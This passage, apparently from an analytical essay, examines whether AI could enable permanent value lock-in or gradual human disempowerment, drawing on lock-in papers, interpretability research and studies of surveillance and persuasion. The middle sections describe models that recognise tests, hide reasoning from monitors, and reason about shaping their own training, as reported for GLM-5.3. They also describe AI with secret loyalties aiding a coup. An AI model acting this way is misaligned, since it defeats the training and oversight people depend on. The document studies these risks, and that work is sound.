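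They are most confident that lock-in could last for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could survive that long while completely stagnant. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, since the sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. Setting aside a possible encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they cautiously put the chance at no less than 20%.

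Neither figure is a forecast. If there were a 20% chance that such a society is feasible, and a 10% chance that people would build one if they could, the chance of getting one would be 2%. That society might also be a good one.

The authors allow three exceptions even for a dominant institution: aliens might be stronger, usable resources will eventually run out, and some physical event could disrupt the whole universe. These exceptions offer little comfort to people living under a tyranny. The authors expect first contact to be billions of years away, and a tyranny that survived until then would have lasted a thousand times as long as the million years Ord gives a typical species.

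### MacAskill's version and Hanson's objections

MacAskill made a similar argument for a general audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). AGI software can be copied exactly and moved to new machines, so an AGI agent is potentially immortal. He describes three ways for people to extend their values into the distant future: building AGI agents that share their goals, writing a specific goal into an AGI, or uploading their own minds. If one set of values then came to dominate the world, perhaps by conquest, no competing values would be left to displace it, and the ruling ideology could last as long as civilization. MacAskill goes beyond arguing that lock-in is feasible and treats it as a real prospect for the near future, suggesting that the values humanity adopts in the next few centuries might shape its whole future.

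In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". He also doubted that an AGI's values would sit in a separate module that learning left untouched.

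Resetting a mind to a stored copy answers much of this. It restores the whole mind, including its knowledge, so it doesn't need a separate module for values. Organisations change partly because people leave, and a commenter on Hanson's post lists departing founders and lost trade secrets among the reasons firms decline. An institution of copied minds would keep its founders and its trade secrets. Software rots largely because people modify it or the systems around it change. A stored copy stays the same, but it becomes less suited to the world as the world changes.

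If the institution resets its systems completely, it avoids the risk that their values will drift as they learn, but it loses what they have learned. Only an institution with no serious rivals can safely accept that loss. Resetting therefore answers Hanson's objection only if the institution is already dominant, and he disputes that it would become dominant.

Hanson argues on the blog Overcoming Bias that competing immortals are as easy to imagine as a single ruler. The only route to dominance he finds in MacAskill's book is "foom", in which one AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he thinks this unlikely. MacAskill says slower takeovers involving many AI systems are also possible, but in Hanson's view he doesn't show how they would produce permanent rule.

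This is a good objection to treating lock-in as likely. It does little damage to *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes that the leading powers agree to create the institution. The authors also sketch a route without a sudden jump. Rival countries could jointly build AI systems committed to a compromise between their interests and give them the military power to enforce it. They call this idea speculative, and they consider agreement between rivals a much larger obstacle than cost. A compromise between several powers might also be much less oppressive than one ruler's victory. (An institution could become more stable in stages, too, an idea that matters more in later work, including MacAskill's 2025 essay.)

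Hanson worries more that attempts to prevent lock-in will cause it. MacAskill wants society to keep a diversity of values and perhaps spend centuries in moral reflection, with rules to stop any one country or ideology from taking over. A central power strong enough to enforce those rules could also impose its own values. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which some institutions must be locked in to prevent something worse, but Hanson says he overlooks the danger of the regulators themselves. Hanson's concern resembles Caplan's about world government. A dominant institution could therefore arise from good intentions, without any AI seizing power.

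### Can anyone read an AI's goals and keep them fixed?

A trained AI is easy to keep unchanged because its maker can save the file, but finding out what goals it has is much harder. In 2022, *AGI and Lock-in* said that an institution willing to pay heavily could probably develop AGI whose thinking was highly transparent, partly by using many AI systems to analyse each component.

The AI company Anthropic long aimed for something close to this. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, tried to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on safety work likely to help within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision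 for Interpretability* (2025).

Partial methods have done better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one AI module to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

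Developers can often use a simpler method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this may be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

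A future institution might still be able to read its AI systems' goals. Anthropic studies models built mainly to be capable, under commercial pressure, whereas a dominant institution could choose less capable systems that were easier to understand and spend a century studying them. But the evidence counts against assuming that AI systems' goals will be readable as soon as AGI arrives. A ruler who wanted to hand the army over to AI soon after that would probably have to do so without being able to fully check its loyalty.

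A disloyal system might also behave well only in tests. OpenAI observed one of its models reasoning at length about how it was being evaluated, which in some scenarios made it hard for researchers to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. *AGI and Lock-in* anticipated the problem and argued that testers at least as capable as the system could remove the clues that it was being tested. This may work for a dominant institution that limits how capable its AI becomes, but it is much less reassuring for a developer whose newest model is also its most capable.

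#### A model that considers its own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research report that, in ordinary test transcripts, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions might affect later training. It sometimes considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

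The model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training wouldn't change those goals. For lock-in, this matters mainly before an institution fixes its systems' values. Once the institution has saved a system and keeps resetting it, there is no further training for the system to influence. But if the system hid its real goals before then, every reset would restore the wrong goals.

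The transcripts do not show that GLM-5.3 has stable goals, that it managed to protect any from training, or that later systems will behave this way. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning came from the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. If so, a different training method might prevent it.

Goals could also persist without any AI trying to preserve them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though OpenAI and Anthropic present their current guidelines as provisional. This would be much weaker than lock-in, because developers could still change the behaviour. But it could carry a mistake into the systems that a future ruler decides to make permanent.

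## Whether accumulated harm leads to lock-in, 2025 and 2026

### Collapse and entrenchment

A ruler who fixes the goals of an AI government still needs electricity, data centres, replacement chips and some way to enforce its decisions. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes, in which power fails on three continents and governments can't respond, would damage all of these. Lock-in therefore can't explain why such a collapse would be permanent. If anything, a collapse that deep would free people from an AI regime, though it would also cause terrible suffering.

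The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine in *AGI and Lock-in* could survive a global disaster only because it would have prepared backup copies and power supplies. A society that has spent years losing its resilience has been losing such protections. One country might come through a worldwide blackout with its data centres intact and then dominate the rest. That country would still be functioning and would rule the survivors, so the outcome would be a dystopia.

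Lock-in could explain why a dystopia lasts, or why people never regain influence in a society that still works. Only some of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario make lock-in more likely. Surveillance and concentrated wealth strengthen whoever controls them, but cyberattacks, distrust and financial instability weaken every government, including one trying to make its rule permanent. The outcome depends partly on which harms grow faster.

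### How people could lose influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over society while it keeps working, without any AI having to seize power or disobey its makers. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them through votes, strikes and consumer choice. They think it may matter more that these systems have always needed people to function, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where this wasn't true. As AI takes over people's roles, these systems stop needing people, and deliberate control weakens too.

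In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can influence what the economy produces because their work earns them money to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere. A firm that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up their replacement. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years might give little warning.

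In the paper's account of culture, ideas spread from host to host. Until now all the hosts have been human, and an ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could spread ideas without that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly.

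Governments educate their citizens and grant them rights partly because they need taxes, skilled workers and motivated soldiers. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If its police and soldiers were also AI systems, it would no longer have to fear a mutiny, and it might predict and stop unrest before it became dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take away revolution as the population's last resort.

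Attempts to protect people in one area can make them more dependent in another. If the state supports everyone who loses their job to AI, people have money again, but the state gains economic power over them. If the state protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they see and hear.

#### Why the authors call it irreversible

People can often force an institution to change by withholding something it needs. In the scenario described in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), they have little left to withhold, and anyone who tries to keep humans involved loses out to a competitor who doesn't. The paper concludes that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. It calls this loss existential because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends, even if nobody lived worse than today. In a more extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for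 land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, and humanity may die out.

Extinction would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but powerless, would be one only if humanity's control over its future is a large part of what makes that future valuable.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument for permanence also differs from the one in *AGI and Lock-in* because it doesn't require anyone to be trying to keep society as it is. Society's leading companies, ideas and goals might change constantly while people continued to lack influence. That could still count as lock-in, since the definition covers any important feature of the long-term future. But no institution would be watching for threats to this state of affairs and removing them. Competition among AI systems might eventually produce a society that gave people some power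 back, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument against this is less detailed than the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution could remain stable.

A disempowered society could also fall to someone who did want to rule forever. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways AI could enable a coup, including AI systems with secret loyalties. A state that has automated its army and ministries has fewer people who might refuse to take part in a coup. A gradual loss of influence could therefore make a sudden seizure of power easier, and the new ruler could then attempt lock-in.

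### Buying stability in stages

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that a new regime could begin by making itself secure for a few decades and use that time to extend its expected life to a few hundred years. At the start, it wouldn't need to be capable of lasting a million years, or have all the money or technology, or even a firm idea of which values it wanted to preserve. There might never be a clear moment at which lock-in happened.

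In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40. If each stage is twice as long as the one before, 17 stages last 1.3 million years. Whether the regime gets that far depends on its risk of falling in each stage.

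| Risk of falling in each stage | Chance of lasting 7 stages (1,270 years) | Chance of lasting 17 stages (1.3 million years) | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every stage | 48% | 17% | 0% |
| 1% in every stage | 93% | 84% | 0% |
| 10% at first, then half as much in each new stage | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Even the top row uses an assumption that favors the regime. Because the stages keep getting longer, a constant 10% risk per stage means that the yearly risk falls from about 1% in the first decade to about 0.00002% in the seventeenth stage. The idea of escape velocity assumes that a regime can use each period of security to gain a longer one. Past dictators did this for a while, but in Sandberg's data their risk of losing power eventually rose again, partly because of age. AI would have to prevent that later rise for a regime to reach escape velocity.

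Accumulated harm could provide the first stage. MacAskill expects rapid technological change to bring new dangers, such as widely accessible bioweapons, and notes that widespread surveillance could reduce some of them while also helping leaders stay in power. This is probably the most plausible link between AI's smaller harms and lock-in, because nobody has to intend a permanent tyranny at the start. Leaders could take on new powers in a real emergency, find those powers useful for themselves, and keep them. This path still requires leaders who want to stay in power and a public that can't or doesn't remove them.

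#### Citizens who never want to rebel

Some of the mechanisms in MacAskill's essay would give people more control over the distant future. Besides AI institutions and rulers who don't age, he considers the ability to design new beings and to make precise changes to one's own mind. A religious zealot, for example, might make his own faith immune to evidence. Other mechanisms would reduce disruption. For example, if society had already discovered every major technology, no new invention could disrupt it.

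MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers would choose their preferences, and he thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create citizens who were certain never to rebel, and would not need to pay for universal surveillance. The result would be what Ord calls a desired dystopia. It could also happen without a dictator. Moral progress may depend on new generations thinking differently from their parents. If so, it would end if all parents designed their children to share their own morals.

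Designing a population is a less immediate danger than surveillance, because a regime would have to control or persuade the people alive today by other means until the designed population took over. It would also need to solve the alignment problem by finding a reliable way to give AI systems the preferences it wanted.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A fall of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that the future's value is fully settled this century, or near certainty that it is partly settled. The estimate is not a probability of dystopia, because a permanent good constitution would reduce the variance just as a permanent tyranny would. MacAskill gives it as his own view,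 without a calculation.

### A locked-in country with rivals

A regime might also lock in its institutions within one country. MacAskill thinks those institutions could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world, or if it could always hold on to its share of power. He adds that two countries could build AI systems to enforce a permanent treaty between them.

Keeping that share of power would be difficult. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill suggests that very advanced technology could make defence permanently easier than attack, especially between star systems. If it doesn't, a locked-in country that froze its AI systems to prevent value drift would fall behind its rivals. Its AI officials wouldn't lose faith on seeing richer neighbours, as Soviet officials did, but the country could still lose a war. Lock-in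 within one country might therefore last a long time, but the case that it would be permanent is much weaker than for a dominant institution.

Rivalry between countries makes it harder for any one regime to become permanent, but it also gives every government a reason to replace soldiers and officials with AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries which keep people in their armies and ministries may fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful economies could end up being the ones where people have the least influence.

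In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that nobody gains extreme power. That would help against a single ruler, but it would do little to relieve the competitive pressure to replace people with AI unless those countries also agreed on limits.

### Would people resist?

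Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out people who fight back. Kasirzadeh describes feedback in which one harm makes another worse, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička says they neglect the opposite feedback, where a harm provokes a response that reduces it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during a strike. The workers AI displaces now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

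Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would each affect the spread of AI differently. People may also act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. Such a break could slow or redirect AI development, so predicting disempowerment might help to prevent it.

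The criticism fits Kasirzadeh's scenario well, because protests and riots in it only add to the disorder. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider redistribution, regulation and revolution and explain how each could fail. Jedlička acknowledges that they discuss revolution, but objects that they simply assume AI security forces would contain it. His own examples do not show that resistance succeeds. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently.

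Resistance might also never begin. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so people may not experience a gradual AI-driven change as a loss. This is possible but hard to test, because people would seem equally content whether AI had changed their values or they simply liked the result. The argument applies much less to the economy, since people notice when they lose their jobs.

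#### Resistance after automation

Jedlička's historical examples come from societies whose governments needed people to work and fight. A strike can stop production, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government. Neither method works if AI replaces the workers and soldiers. Elections matter only as long as someone is willing and able to enforce the result. People would have lost their most effective peaceful methods, though they could still sabotage data centres or seek help from abroad.

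Timing therefore matters more than whether people are willing to resist. While a government still depends on them, they have a good chance of slowing automation or setting conditions on it. Once it doesn't, the same resistance might achieve very little. That dependence would probably end gradually. An army without human infantry might still need human technicians, and a few hundred of them who could switch it off would have enormous leverage, but they would be much easier to watch or bribe than a million soldiers.

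### Evidence on surveillance, persuasion and protest

#### Facial recognition in China

The most detailed evidence on AI and political control comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below the province, quarter by quarter.

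When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police and security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter. Something else, such as local economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To account for this, a second analysis used only the variation in unrest predicted by local weather and by unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

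The purchases also seem to have curbed unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already acquired more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. The suppliers benefited too, producing about 49% more software products within two years of their first contract of this kind.

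In this case, resistance fed the harm that provoked it, since protest led the authorities to buy tools that weakened later protest. But the study is far from evidence that such harm is permanent. It covers a few years of local unrest under a regime that was already secure and still relied on human police. It also measures protest by the public, whereas Caplan thought doubts among senior officials were the main danger to such regimes. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, and they say the cycle of repression and innovation is not inevitable.

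#### Covert and open persuasion

Experiments on persuasion bear on the cultural route to disempowerment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

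AI is good at open argument. In four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it supplied more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI is having this kind of effect outside experiments. A likely reason, offered by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, is that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

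A government could force people to have such conversations, for example in schools, so the small covert effect is only partly reassuring. The study also didn't measure what decades of AI-made news, entertainment and companionship would do. A 1-point shift every eight weeks would add up to 6.5 points a year, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the shift to repeat. And the large effect of one conversation doesn't show that people's views would stay changed, let alone that people would become unable to change them back.

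Research on individual chatbot users has a similar limit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations, including cases where AI distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically their own. It describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the disempowerment it studies. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot can stop using it, but avoiding AI is much harder when their employer, the courts and the tax office all run on it.

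#### Protest against AI

Some people are already resisting AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, union bargaining, and attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, though he says the protests are not yet large enough to stop AI from spreading. Some American communities have also voted against data centres in local ballots.

The local votes support Jedlička's view that the spread of AI provokes organised opposition, and they affect something any AI regime would need. But a company that loses in one town can try to build in another. The votes also took place in a country where officials still carry out election results and the police are human. A harder test would be a vote against a government that had already automated its police.
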